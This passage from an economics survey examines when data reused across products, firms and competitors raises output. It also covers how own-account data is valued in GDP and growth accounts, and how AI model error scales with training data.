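where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods a product has been on sale. With 100 products and 25 periods, the sum is 0.30. Four times as many products would reduce it to 0.25, and four times as long a history would reduce it to 0.20.

Longer sales histories improved Amazon's demand forecasts, but data on additional products had essentially no effect. A long record of one toaster's sales helps Amazon predict demand for that toaster, while records of other toasters add almost nothing. Amazon is a favourable setting for reuse because one company holds all the data and doesn't risk helping a competitor by reusing it. If reuse fails even within Amazon, a carmaker is unlikely to learn much from a supermarket's data.

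An example shows why data from extra products might stop helping. Suppose a shop wants to estimate the average weekly sales of a new umbrella. Sales of any one umbrella vary from week to week with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 units, and average sales vary between umbrellas with a standard deviation of 5. If the shop uses one week of the new umbrella's sales as its estimate, the expected squared error is 20², or 400. If it instead uses the average from long records of K other umbrellas, the expected squared error is 25 + 25/K.

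| Other umbrellas with long records | Expected squared error | Equivalent weeks of the new umbrella's own sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8 |
| 10 | 27.5 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 25.25 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 25.03 | 16.0 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 16 |

The shop cannot learn from other umbrellas how the new one differs from them, no matter how many it studies. Their records are never worth more than 16 weeks of the new umbrella's own sales, and the first ten umbrellas provide most of that value. A category with thousands of products would be near the bottom of the table. Amazon's flat result may therefore mean that learning across products had already provided most of its benefit, rather than that it never happened.

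Either explanation counts against the assumption that all firms' data forms one pool, because sharing raises long-run growth only if each additional firm's records keep helping. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, outside data cannot replace a firm's own. With η at 0.06, ten times as much outside data then raises output per person by about 7.6 percent if its weight is one half, and by about 0.15 percent if its weight is 0.01. For sales forecasts within a category, Amazon's experience suggests a weight much closer to 0.01.

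### What Chinese police video did for commercial software

Data can help a second product when both products do nearly the same job. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that supply facial-recognition software to police and other public-security agencies. Their contracts give them access to surveillance video that nobody else can buy. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can use this video, or a program trained on it, to develop commercial products such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

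Beraja and colleagues compared companies that all had public-security contracts but gained access to different amounts of data. Comparing them with companies that had no such contracts would have been misleading, because contracts also bring money and prestige and tend to go to stronger companies. The study classed a contract as data-rich if the prefecture (a unit of local government) had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident at the time. It used cameras per resident because repeated sightings of the same face make better training data. The first contract was data-rich for 387 companies and data-scarce for 532.

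Chinese companies have to register new software with the government, so Beraja and colleagues could count each company's products before and after its first contract. Before the contract, the two groups were releasing software at similar rates relative to their usual levels. Afterwards, companies with data-rich contracts pulled ahead:

| Time since first contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
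|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The commercial gain after three years equals 20.2 percent of the commercial software companies had produced before the contract. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and the estimate at 18 months is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The gain occurred even though work for the police takes engineers' time that could have gone into commercial products. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released more commercial software, so a decline in their output does not explain the gap.

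Data-rich contracts might have helped for reasons other than data. Beraja and colleagues checked several:

- **Money and local wealth.** The result held when they adjusted for the value of the contract, income per person in the prefecture and the tasks that the contract required.
- **Stronger companies.** Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had raised more capital. Adjusting for these differences and for earlier software production barely changed the estimate.
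- **Reputation.** A first contract should do less for the reputation of a subsidiary whose parent group already has government work. The gain remained among such subsidiaries.
- **Political connections.** The gain also remained after they excluded contracts in Beijing and Shanghai, and contracts in a company's home province.

These checks make data the most likely explanation, although they cannot rule out every other advantage of working in a heavily monitored city. Some software may also have been mislabelled, because the neural network that classified products by their descriptions had a median accuracy of only 72 percent in identifying the intended customer. Government software increased more than commercial software, so police products mislabelled as commercial could inflate the commercial figure. Beraja and colleagues left out products with no clear customer, and stricter cut-offs for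 the commercial label did not change the result, so mislabelling probably does not explain the whole gain.

It is less clear whether the companies trained new commercial programs on the police video or adapted programs they had already trained for the police. Beraja and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, however, a trained program is an idea, so adapting one is the familiar reuse of an idea, in this case one produced from data. A company could do this even if the police forbade any commercial use of the video itself.

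The companies may also have learned to handle large amounts of data. Those with data-rich contracts released more software for storing and transmitting data, which fits this explanation. Beraja and colleagues tested whether this learning accounted for the commercial gain by adjusting for how much of this software each company had produced before its contract, and the gain hardly changed. The test is indirect, because a company's earlier output of such software only roughly indicates what it later learned from working for the police.

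The study measures the number of products, not profits or output, and cannot measure exactly how much more data one company received than another, so it provides no estimate of η. It also covers only reuse within a company, between two products that both recognise faces. It does not show whether the video would have helped a competitor or a company that makes speech-recognition software.

### When two products have the same users

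Data collected for one product can also improve another that does a different job, if the same people use both. A search engine is a small-scale example if each query is treated as a separate product. Someone who searches for "python" may mean the programming language or the snake. If they recently looked up coding courses, they probably mean the language, and the result they click then helps predict what other programmers are likely to want.

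Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, tested this idea on about 80 million Yahoo searches made by some 29 million users in July 2010. They judged a search's results to be good if the user's last click was on the top unpaid result. They asked whether results for a query improved faster when the people searching for it had longer search histories.

Among queries whose top result was the last click in 25 percent of early searches, this share rose over the month by about 8 percentage points when the query was common and users' histories were long, compared with about 4.8 points when histories were short. The difference in history was modest, at about 4.8 recorded searches per user compared with 2.8. The true histories were longer, because Yahoo released only a random sample of its traffic.

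Additional searches for the same query had diminishing returns. Longer user histories made each additional search more informative, but returns still diminished. The published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), also concludes that data about users makes learning across users more efficient, and that economists who ignore this could underestimate the advantage of scale. According to *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), an intermediate version, a search engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with the same number of users.

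The study was observational, and people who search often may differ from those who don't, for example by phrasing their queries more precisely. Schaefer and Sapi adjusted for each query's initial quality, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also cite earlier work by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, who found no sign that search results got worse when search engines kept personal data for a shorter time. The findings may differ because Schaefer and Sapi had more detailed records, or because old histories matter less than recent ones.

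*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment in online news that compared articles chosen by an algorithm with those chosen by human editors. Data about the individual reader was much more effective than data about readers in general, but its returns diminished quickly. A company that adds a second service may therefore gain a lot from what it already knows about its users, but much less from a third or fourth source of data about them.

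### What happens when competitors share

Search engines would benefit most from each other's data on rare queries, for which a small engine may have almost no clicks of its own. In *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Tobias Klein and colleagues found that rare queries made up 74 percent of traffic in their data and explained the overall differences in quality between search engines. In an experiment that kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed, more data on rare queries improved its results.

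Because the algorithm stayed the same, better engineering cannot explain the improvement. Klein and colleagues conclude that large search engines would have to share data for the market to become more competitive, but that sharing alone would not be enough. A small engine with good results still has to persuade people to switch.

Relying on a competitor's data also carries a risk. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen studied a field experiment at a newcomer to online search that had been using the market leader's suggestions to complete users' queries. Borrowed suggestions can improve a new service immediately, but a firm that depends on them may be slower to build up its own data. If the leader later withdraws access, the newcomer could be worse off than if it had built up its own data from the start.

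Lenders began sharing data long before search engines existed. A credit bureau collects repayment records from many lenders and supplies them to others, so a bank considering a mortgage can see how the applicant repaid a car loan from a competitor. Records from one loan product are useful for another because the borrower is the same. But lenders have a reason to keep their records private, since a bank can charge its reliable customers more if no other lender knows they are reliable. To counter this, bureaus commonly require lenders to contribute records in return for access.

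Better information about borrowers raises output only if it changes decisions. Suppose half of all borrowers cost a lender $20 each in expected losses and the other half cost $100. A lender that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone $60 to cover its losses. With shared records, competing lenders would charge $20 and $100, so safe borrowers would gain $40 each and risky ones would lose the same amount. That is only a transfer, but the new prices could also change who borrows. For example, a safe borrower who could earn $45 by buying a van would refuse a loan at $60 but accept one at $20.

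In *Data for Inclusion*, Vallarino (2025) estimated what borrowers in Uruguay gain when lenders can see on-time payments as well as missed ones. Such records became available through Equifax's Score+ credit score. In a simulation based on a 2021 household survey, interest payments as a share of income fell by more than 17 percent on average for the households that benefited, and the poverty rate fell from 9.2 to 8.4 percent.

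This is weak evidence that sharing lowers borrowing costs, because the result is largely built into the simulation. Vallarino cut interest rates by 15 to 30 percent for households with good repayment behaviour, based on data from the provider, and left everyone else's rate unchanged, so interest payments had to fall. The simulation also leaves out borrowers like those in the example whose rates would rise once lenders could identify the risk. It is more useful for showing who might benefit. Scores improved most for households in the middle of the income range, while the poorest tenth and those just above them gained little, probably because they had too few financial records to share.

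### When reuse pays

The umbrella example helps explain why these results differ so much. Outside data is worth more when the two products are more alike. If the averages of different umbrellas varied by only 1 unit instead of 5, perfect knowledge of the category would be worth 400 weeks of a new umbrella's own sales data instead of 16. Police and retail face recognition are alike, as are two search engines answering the same rare query. Exported Facebook data was little use to other companies because most of what they wanted to build had too little in common with Facebook.

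The value of shared data also depends on how much data the recipient already has. For an umbrella with four weeks of sales data, adding the equivalent of 16 more weeks cuts the typical error in its estimated average sales from 10 units to about 4.5. For an umbrella with four years of sales data, the same addition cuts the error by less than 4 percent. Data sharing therefore helps most with new firms, new products and rare cases, and adds little for a well-established product even if the shared records are highly relevant.

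Reuse is also easier within one company. The Chinese companies lost nothing by reusing data, because both products were their own. Competitors need a reason to share, and credit bureaus provide one by giving access only to those that contribute. Even then, the recipient needs staff and software that can turn the records into a better product, and adapting the records may cost more than it is worth.

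Sharing data between products can have a level effect without a growth effect. In the umbrella example, records from older products give every new product a head start, which can make the whole economy more productive. But the head start barely gets longer as the economy grows. Going from 100 umbrellas to 1,000 adds only about a day to a head start of nearly 16 weeks. The same limit would apply to automation if data from one task were only partly relevant to the next. Sharing can raise growth permanently only if firms keep finding new sources of data with information the old ones could not provide.

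## How much does data add to measured output and productivity?

Most of the data firms use does not yet appear in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Santiago Calderón (2026) estimates in *Toward Economics Statistics On* that American firms and governments invested $875 billion in data in 2024, about 3 percent of GDP. Other estimates range from about 0.5 to nearly 8 percent of output, mainly because they measure different things.

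### Why most data is missing from GDP

Firms make most of their data themselves, so there is no invoice to show what it is worth. When a supermarket buys a delivery van, statisticians record the purchase as investment. But when its staff build a database of customers' orders, their wages count as a running cost of selling groceries under the rules that the United States still follows, even if the database stays useful for years.

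Customers also exchange data for services, which economists call data barter. Suppose a company gives away a weather app and collects its users' location records in return. A year of forecasts would sell for $10, and one user's records are worth $10 to the company. If the two sides paid each other in cash, GDP would include $10 of consumption and $10 of investment. Because they swap the app for the records, GDP includes neither. Farboodi and Veldkamp use data barter to explain why companies give away apps that are expensive to develop. They do so because the company is investing in data whenever somebody uses the app.

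*The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) generalizes this reasoning. If customers receive full value for data worth D, GDP is too low by 2D. A firm with market power can give its customers less. If its price is µ times its marginal cost, the paper assumes that it gives them only D/µ, so GDP is too low by (1 + 1/µ) × D. With µ at 1.25, the weather company would give its customers $8 for records worth $10, and GDP would be $18 too low.

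GDP statistics already capture some barter. Fernald (2026), in *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"*, gives the example of a pharmacy that sells two $10 bottles of shampoo for the price of one to customers with a discount card. The accounts record two bottles at $5 each, so they include all the shampoo. GDP also misses no consumption when a company pays a focus group in cash, because it already covers what the participants buy with the money. Omissions are more serious for services that have no price. Fernald cites research that values free online services at several percent of GDP, but this is what the services are worth to users, not what firms gain from the data.

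### The new accounting rule

The System of National Accounts is the United Nations standard for compiling GDP. Its 2025 revision treats own-account data, which an organisation produces for its own use, as an asset. The UN wants countries to adopt the change in 2029 or 2030. The revision removes an inconsistency, because a database built for sale already counted as investment while an identical one built for the firm's own use did not.

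Suppose a supermarket company buys groceries for $80 million and sells them for $100 million. It pays $15 million in wages, including $1 million to people who build a customer database. Its $20 million contribution to GDP consists of $15 million in wages and $5 million in profit before depreciation. The new rule also counts the database as output. If statisticians value the database at the $1 million it cost, the company's contribution to GDP rises to $21 million and its profit before depreciation rises to $6 million, although it has no more cash than before.

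Government data adds less to GDP than business data does. Statisticians value government output at cost and already count the wages of the staff who produce the data, so counting the data as an asset raises GDP only by its yearly depreciation.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, plans to count only digital data that an organisation uses in production for more than a year. It leaves out purchased data and data for research and development (R&D), which other parts of the accounts cover, and the work of analysing data. By-products such as payroll and sales records count only if someone deliberately stores or organises them for another use.

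### Valuing data by what it costs to make

Own-account data has no market price, so Santiago Calderón, who works at BEA, adds up what it costs to produce:

data investment = markup × sum over occupations of (workers × average wage × share of time spent on data)

BEA selects the occupations that are likely to produce lasting data. To estimate the share of time that workers in each occupation spend on data, it then calculates the share of the occupation's online job advertisements that ask for relevant skills, such as database management. The estimates are 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators, 40 percent for data scientists, 30 percent for accountants and 10 percent for software developers.

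These rates already exclude time that the accounts count as R&D or software. For example, if the initial rate for an occupation is 40 percent but 20 percent of its workers mainly do R&D, BEA lowers the rate to 32 percent.

The markup covers costs other than labour, such as computers and electricity. It is the ratio of total output to labour costs in the data processing and computer programming industries, averaged over ten years. With a markup of 2, for example, ten database administrators who each earn $100,000 would produce data worth $1.2 million a year (2 × 10 × $100,000 × 0.6).

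By this method, American investment in data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024. Adjusted for price changes, it grew by an average of 4.5 percent a year. BEA assumes that data loses a third of its value every year, so the stock was worth $1,966 billion in 2024, little more than two years' investment.

The estimate depends heavily on the time shares, since halving every share would halve the total. A job advertisement that lists database skills does not show how many hours the new employee will spend on databases, and BEA applies the same share to an occupation in every industry. Earlier BEA research estimated investment at $72 billion in 2003, while the new series puts it at $205 billion in 1997. Part of the gap arises because the earlier figure covered only businesses, but its size also shows how much the result depends on the method.

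### What happens to growth and productivity

Growth accounting divides the growth of output into contributions from each input and a remainder. An input's contribution is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If data earns 3 percent of national income and the amount of data grows by 5 percent a year, data contributes 0.15 percentage points to growth. The remainder is total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the part of output growth that the measured inputs do not explain.

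Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, added own-account data to the American growth accounts for 2002–2024. The figures are percentage points of growth per year, and small discrepancies are due to rounding:

| Source of growth | Without data | With data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-related capital, including data | 0.380 | 0.513 | +0.133 |
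| Data alone | 0 | 0.153 | +0.153 |
| Other capital | 0.584 | 0.563 | −0.021 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 | −0.017 |
| TFP | 0.629 | 0.605 | −0.024 |
| GDP growth | 2.203 | 2.275 | +0.071 |

Including data raises the contribution of IT-related capital by about a third. The increase is slightly smaller than data's own contribution because the income shares of software, computers and communications equipment shrink when data also has a share.

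Counting data as investment raises the level of GDP much more than its growth rate, because it raises GDP in every year, including the first. Growth is faster only because data investment grows faster than the rest of the economy. If data investment is about 3 percent of GDP and grows about 2.3 percentage points faster than everything else, it adds about 0.07 percentage points to GDP growth.

Counting data lowers measured productivity growth because it adds more to input growth (0.095 points) than to output growth (0.071 points). According to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, some of what looked like higher productivity was capital accumulation. The correction is about 4 percent of TFP growth, so uncounted data of this kind explains very little of American productivity growth.

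The effect of counting data differs between industries. Oil and gas extraction and computer systems design have some of the largest reductions in measured productivity growth. Measured growth rises in education and legal services because the newly counted output of data grew faster than the newly counted inputs.

These accounts also imply a value for the data elasticity, η. Samuels and colleagues note that an input's share of income equals its elasticity under standard assumptions about competitive markets. The stock of data grew by 4.6 percent a year and contributed 0.153 percentage points to growth, so its income share, and therefore η, was about 0.033. That is near the bottom of the 0.03 to 0.12 range that Jones and Tonetti tried, and a little above the range suggested by the costs of Europe's privacy law. But the calculation values data at cost and assumes that it earns the same rate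 of return as an industry's other capital, so it is not an independent measurement of how productive data is.

### Valuing data by better forecasts

A database's cost can differ greatly from its value to a business. Farboodi and Veldkamp, like Bhutani and colleagues, therefore value data by how much it improves forecasts. Both teams compare American public companies' published sales forecasts with their actual sales. They assume that a firm with accurate sales forecasts is also good at predicting other things that matter to it, such as costs and stock levels.

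Farboodi and Veldkamp fit their model to the path of American GDP, to survey evidence that a one-point rise in uncertainty cuts firms' investment by 7.5 percent, and to BEA's earlier estimate of $72 billion for 2003. (They give this as 0.25 percent of GDP, but it was about 0.6 percent.) To value the data that customers handed over in a given year, they remove that year's new data from the model and calculate how much less the firms are worth. The loss is between 3 and 6 percent of GDP for 2003–2018 and is highest in 2018. The BEA estimate has little influence on the later results because its effect fades almost entirely within five years.

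Farboodi and Veldkamp also calculate that without any data, GDP would have been 12 percent lower in 2003 and 22 percent lower in 2018. They calculate that unlimited data would have raised GDP by almost 30 percent in 2003 and by 12 percent in 2018. By these figures, firms had achieved a little under a third of the possible gain from data in 2003 and about two-thirds in 2018. The remaining gain shrank because forecasts had already improved.

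Bhutani and colleagues instead look for a direct link between forecasts and profits. They compare two predictions of a firm's annual revenue, one that anybody could make from the previous year's revenue and one that the firm published early in the year. After they exclude the part of the error that nobody could have predicted, the expected squared error of the firm's own forecast is 71 percent smaller for the median firm. They attribute the improvement to the firm's private data.

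Bhutani and colleagues estimate the value of this accuracy from how a firm's profits change as its forecasts improve. A 1 percent smaller squared error is associated with 0.011 percent higher gross profit, so private data raises the median firm's gross profit by about 1.4 percent. After correcting for the tendency of profitable firms to generate more data, they value a year's new data at about $700 per employee in 2002 prices. If that value applied to every American worker, the total would be about 0.75 percent of GDP, which they double to 1.5 percent to allow for barter. If only the firms in their sample had valuable data, the doubled figure would be about 0.1 percent.

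The estimate stayed close to 1.5 percent for most of 2003–2022, even though the yearly flow of new data roughly doubled. Firms already knew more by the end of the period, so each new piece of data improved their forecasts less.

Fernald objects to both halves of the 1.5 percent. The barter half is an assumption, since Bhutani and colleagues measured only what data is worth to firms. The investment half is probably too high, because the method counts public information other than the previous year's revenue as private data. In early 2008, for example, a forecast based on 2007 revenue would have missed the recession, but firms could already see retail sales and employment falling in published statistics. Fernald leaves out the barter half and, as a judgement rather than an estimate, cuts the investment half by a third, which leaves about 0.5 percent of GDP.

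The link between forecasts and profits may also arise because good managers both forecast well and earn higher profits, as Papanikolaou (2026) suggests in *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data*. The estimated link halved when Bhutani and colleagues compared each firm only with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences in management. But a new chief executive could still improve forecasts and profits at the same time.

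Other problems make the estimate too low. Papanikolaou points out that data may be most valuable when it prevents a rare disaster, such as running out of a vital part, and a method built around the median firm gives such cases little weight. Fernald adds that better forecasts are only a small part of what data does. Google's data is valuable mainly because its products depend on it, not because it helps Google predict its own revenue.

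### Why the two forecast-based estimates differ

Farboodi and Veldkamp's figure of 3–6 percent counts the value of data once, while Bhutani and colleagues' figure of 1.5 percent counts it twice. Counting it once lowers the second figure to 0.75 percent, which widens the gap between the two.

One reason is that a good forecast is worth different amounts in the two models. Farboodi and Veldkamp infer its value largely from how strongly investment responds to uncertainty, while Bhutani and colleagues infer it from the weak link between a firm's forecasts and its profits. Bhutani and colleagues also exclude what a firm could have predicted from its past revenue.

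The models also differ in how fast data ages. With Farboodi and Veldkamp's parameters, a firm whose squared forecast error is 0.02, about the average in Bhutani and colleagues' sample, loses about 8 percent of its knowledge in a year. Bhutani and colleagues put the loss for the median firm at 76 percent. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a benefit that starts at $1 a year is worth about $8.70 if it shrinks by 8 percent a year, but only $1.30 if it shrinks by 76 percent. Depreciation alone could therefore account for much of the gap between the estimates, although this comparison exaggerates its effect because an extra unit of knowledge ages faster than the average unit.

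The lower estimate is better supported, because it uses the profits of individual firms, while the higher one depends on how a model of the whole economy responds to uncertainty. However, the loss of 76 percent a year that Bhutani and colleagues assume is much faster than the ageing Valavi and colleagues found in Reddit posts on any of the topics described earlier. If firms' data lasts longer than assumed, it is worth more than Bhutani and colleagues estimate.

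### Data within intangible capital

*Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity* (Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2024) defines data more broadly than BEA does. It includes raw records, organised databases and "data intelligence", meaning the practical conclusions that firms draw from data, such as a cheaper delivery route or a better advertising plan. BEA leaves out data intelligence, the largest of the three categories.

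Using the cost method, Corrado and colleagues estimate that data production in nine European countries averaged 7.8 percent of market-sector value added in 2010–2019, ranging from 5.2 percent in Italy to 9.1 percent in the United Kingdom. Statistics Canada, which pioneered the method, had earlier estimated that Canadian investment in data was 1.75 to 2.25 percent of GDP in 2018, but it left out the use of data in engineering design and business operations.

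Much of this data is already part of intangible capital, which consists of assets without physical form, such as software, designs, brands and staff training. Corrado and colleagues conclude that about half of intangible capital is essentially data. A marketing campaign based on customers' browsing records, for instance, is an investment in both data and a brand. Adding 7.8 percent to an estimate of all intangible investment would therefore count many assets twice.

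Corrado and colleagues also argue that data can slow productivity growth when firms keep it to themselves. TFP growth includes spillovers, the benefits firms get from other firms' investment without paying for them. A shopkeeper can copy a competitor's new store layout after visiting. If the competitor instead uses private records of millions of clicks to design its website, outsiders can see the finished page but not the hundreds of versions that failed. As more investment depends on private data, firms learn less from each other.

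Corrado and colleagues estimate that data adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth by making intangible investment more efficient. Weaker spillovers may have taken 0.3 to 0.4 points off TFP growth, more than cancelling the gain. That would mean the economy produced less than it could have, whereas the 0.024 points in the American accounts only reflect growth moved from one heading to another.

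The argument fits evidence that the most productive firms have pulled further ahead of others in their industries. But some firms also have more trouble than others financing intangible investment, which helps explain that gap. The estimate of 0.3 to 0.4 points comes from a model, not from observing firms that lost access to other firms' knowledge, so it is much less certain than the idea behind it.

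### The estimates compared

| Source | What it measures | Method | Place and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago Calderón | Investment in own-account data, without analysis | Cost | United States, 2024 | $875 billion, about 3% of GDP |
| Samuels and colleagues | Contribution of own-account data to GDP growth | Growth accounting, with data valued at cost | United States, 2002–2024 | 0.15 points a year |
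| Farboodi and Veldkamp | Data that customers barter for goods and services | Forecast accuracy in a model of the whole economy | United States, 2003–2018 | 3–6% of GDP |
| Bhutani and colleagues | Firms' private data, plus an equal amount for barter | Forecast accuracy and firms' profits | United States, 2003–2022 | About 1.5% of GDP |
| Fernald | Firms' private data only | Bhutani and colleagues' estimate, adjusted by judgement | United States, 2003–2022 | About 0.5% of GDP |
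| Corrado and colleagues | Raw data, databases and data intelligence | Cost | Nine European countries, 2010–2019 | 7.8% of market-sector value added |
| Statistics Canada | Raw data, databases and data science | Cost | Canada, 2018 | 1.75–2.25% of GDP |

These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. The cost estimates count a supermarket's database of orders through staff wages, and the forecast estimates count it through more accurate sales forecasts. But each method also includes things the other leaves out. Fernald gives the example of Sears, Roebuck, an American mail-order company that could have used paper records to predict demand a century ago. The forecast method would count that knowledge, but the new accounting rule would not, because it covers only digital data.

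### Why cost-based accounts miss the gains from reuse

The cost of producing a dataset does not depend on how many firms use it. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a road map for its own vans, then lets 20 other delivery firms use it for free. If each of those firms saves $1 million a year, the national accounts still record $10 million of investment in data. The $20 million of yearly savings appears as higher productivity in the delivery industry. GDP can include the extra output that reuse makes possible, but growth accounting attributes that output to total factor productivity (TFP) instead of data.

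Any productivity gain from public data also appears in the industries that use it. Corrado and colleagues cite an Open Data Institute estimate that open government data, such as maps, addresses and weather records, adds about 0.5 percent of GDP to the British economy every year. In the American accounts, general government has zero TFP growth by definition, because statisticians value its output at cost. If free weather records help farmers and airlines, the benefit appears in the productivity of farming and air travel.

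The price a firm receives for its data, such as a licence fee for AI training data, measures part of the data's value to others. A buyer pays only if it expects to gain more than the price, and firms that share data through a public archive or a credit bureau may pay little or nothing for each other's records.

The cost method also gives a low value to data that arises as a by-product. Bhutani and colleagues note that customers supply much of a firm's data by buying things, so the data can cost far less than it is worth. The method can also overvalue data, because it counts the wages of people who build a database as investment even if nobody benefits from the database.

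Methods based on profits avoid that error but can leave out even more of the gains from reuse. When two competing firms have the same data, as in Liu and colleagues' example, competition forces them to pass the whole cost saving on to customers. An estimate based on the firms' profits would therefore value the data at zero.

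## How much do AI models gain from more data?

Developers can measure what data does for an AI model without knowing anyone's profits. They train the same kind of model on datasets of different sizes and record how many mistakes each version makes. The results usually fit a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. For data alone, the formula is

error = E + k × D^(−β)

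D is the amount of data, k is a constant, and β measures how quickly more data reduces error. E is the error that no amount of data can remove, like the random part of customers' taste in Farboodi and Veldkamp's forecasting model.

### Early results from images and text

Jones and Tonetti calculated five values of β from image-recognition experiments that researchers at Google and Facebook published in 2015 and 2017. The values range from 0.033 to 0.143, with an average of 0.082. If E is zero, doubling the data multiplies the error rate by 2^(−0.082), or 0.945, which is a cut of 5.5 percent. (The 2019 working paper gives 5.9 percent, which is closer to the rise in the inverse of the error rate.)

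At the average β, halving the error would take about 4,700 times as much data. Jones and Tonetti cite other early experiments, on speech, translation and images, that found β between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.35, halving the error would take about seven times as much data. Jones and Tonetti's version of the formula has no E, and the errors in the Google experiments showed no sign of levelling off at 300 million images.

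For language models, the best-known formula is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

error = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, pieces of text that average about 0.8 of an English word. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the error due to the unpredictability of language itself, the second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from training on too little text (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*).

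More data reduces total error by less than β suggests, because it doesn't change the other two terms. Suppose E is 1.7, the other terms are 0.1 each and β is 0.3. Doubling the data cuts the third term by 19 percent but total error by only 1 percent, from 1.90 to 1.88.

The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to P × D, the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The Chinchilla results suggested using about 20 tokens per parameter, so a developer who followed that ratio with ten times the computing power would make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large.

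### Why β is not the data elasticity

The data elasticity, η, measures how output responds to data, whereas β measures how error responds. The two are equal if productivity is the inverse of the error rate, but Jones and Tonetti see no reason why it should be. Suppose a program makes mistakes on 2 percent of the items it handles and β is 0.082. Doubling its data lowers the error rate to 1.89 percent. The value of this improvement depends on the work:

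| Measure of the program's value | Before | After | Gain | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the error rate | 50 | 52.9 | 5.8% | 0.08 |
| Share of invoices read correctly | 98.0% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Share of 100-step jobs finished without a mistake | 13.3% | 14.8% | 12% | 0.16 |

A company whose staff can easily correct a misread invoice gains almost nothing from the extra data. A company that needs 100 correct steps in a row gains far more, because a small improvement at each step adds up over the whole job. The last two measures cannot exceed 100 percent, so their η eventually shrinks towards zero as the program improves, even if the error rate can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

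Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the missing step between technical and economic measures a "translation gap". *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) helps to narrow it with an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Those with a model took 6.3 percent less time per task for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

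Merali varied computing power, not data, but the result gives a rough upper limit on the effect of data. If ten times the computing power means 3.2 times the data, and all the time saved is attributed to data, the elasticity of output per hour with respect to data is just under 0.06. The true figure should be lower, because the models were also larger. This limit is close to Jones and Tonetti's baseline η only by coincidence, since theirs covers far more than office tasks done with a chatbot.

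In the same experiment, output quality rose with computing power when models worked alone, but not when people worked with them, perhaps because people stopped once the work was good enough. Participants used text chat with few other tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that carry out long jobs by themselves.

### Better data and fine-tuning

The number of tokens is a crude measure of data because models learn more from some text than from other text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) added a quality score to the Chinchilla law and tested it by adding different amounts of noise to training data. With cleaner data, a much smaller model could reach the same error. Moderate noise did limited harm. But random noise is easier to study than the faults of real web pages, and a false claim repeated on thousands of pages may affect a model more.

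Strict filtering raises quality but leaves less text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier research in which the benefit of filtering depended on the computing budget. A developer with a small budget might do best to train once on the highest-quality tenth of a web archive. With a hundred times the budget, the same developer would have to repeat that tenth many times, and fresh text of lower quality could be more useful than more repetition.

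The best data also depends on the size of the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports that mathematics and worked question-and-answer examples helped small models quickly but then added little more, while ordinary web text became more valuable as models grew. A value of β measured on a small model may therefore mislead a developer choosing data for a large one.

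Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task, needs much less data but also has diminishing returns. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ran fine-tuning experiments with different amounts of data, training and model size. They conclude that good accuracy can be fairly cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. For illustration, suppose β is 0.3 and a hospital's program misreads 10 percent of scans after training on 1,000 labelled examples. Each halving of the error then takes ten times as many examples:

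| Labelled scans | Error rate | Extra scans read correctly per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | – |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25% | 1.25 |

The hospital may reasonably stop at 10,000 scans if staff check the program's work anyway. But if the program can replace those checks only once its error rate falls to 1.25 percent, the last 900,000 scans could be worth more than all the others.

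### Sharing a dataset and repeating it

Because data is nonrival, many developers can train on the same text. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the language model of that name come from a collection that the chip company NVIDIA released to the public.

A single developer can also train one model on the same text several times. The model tends to learn less from each additional pass because it has already learned much of what the text contains. The text would still be as useful as ever to a new model, so these diminishing returns are consistent with data being nonrival.

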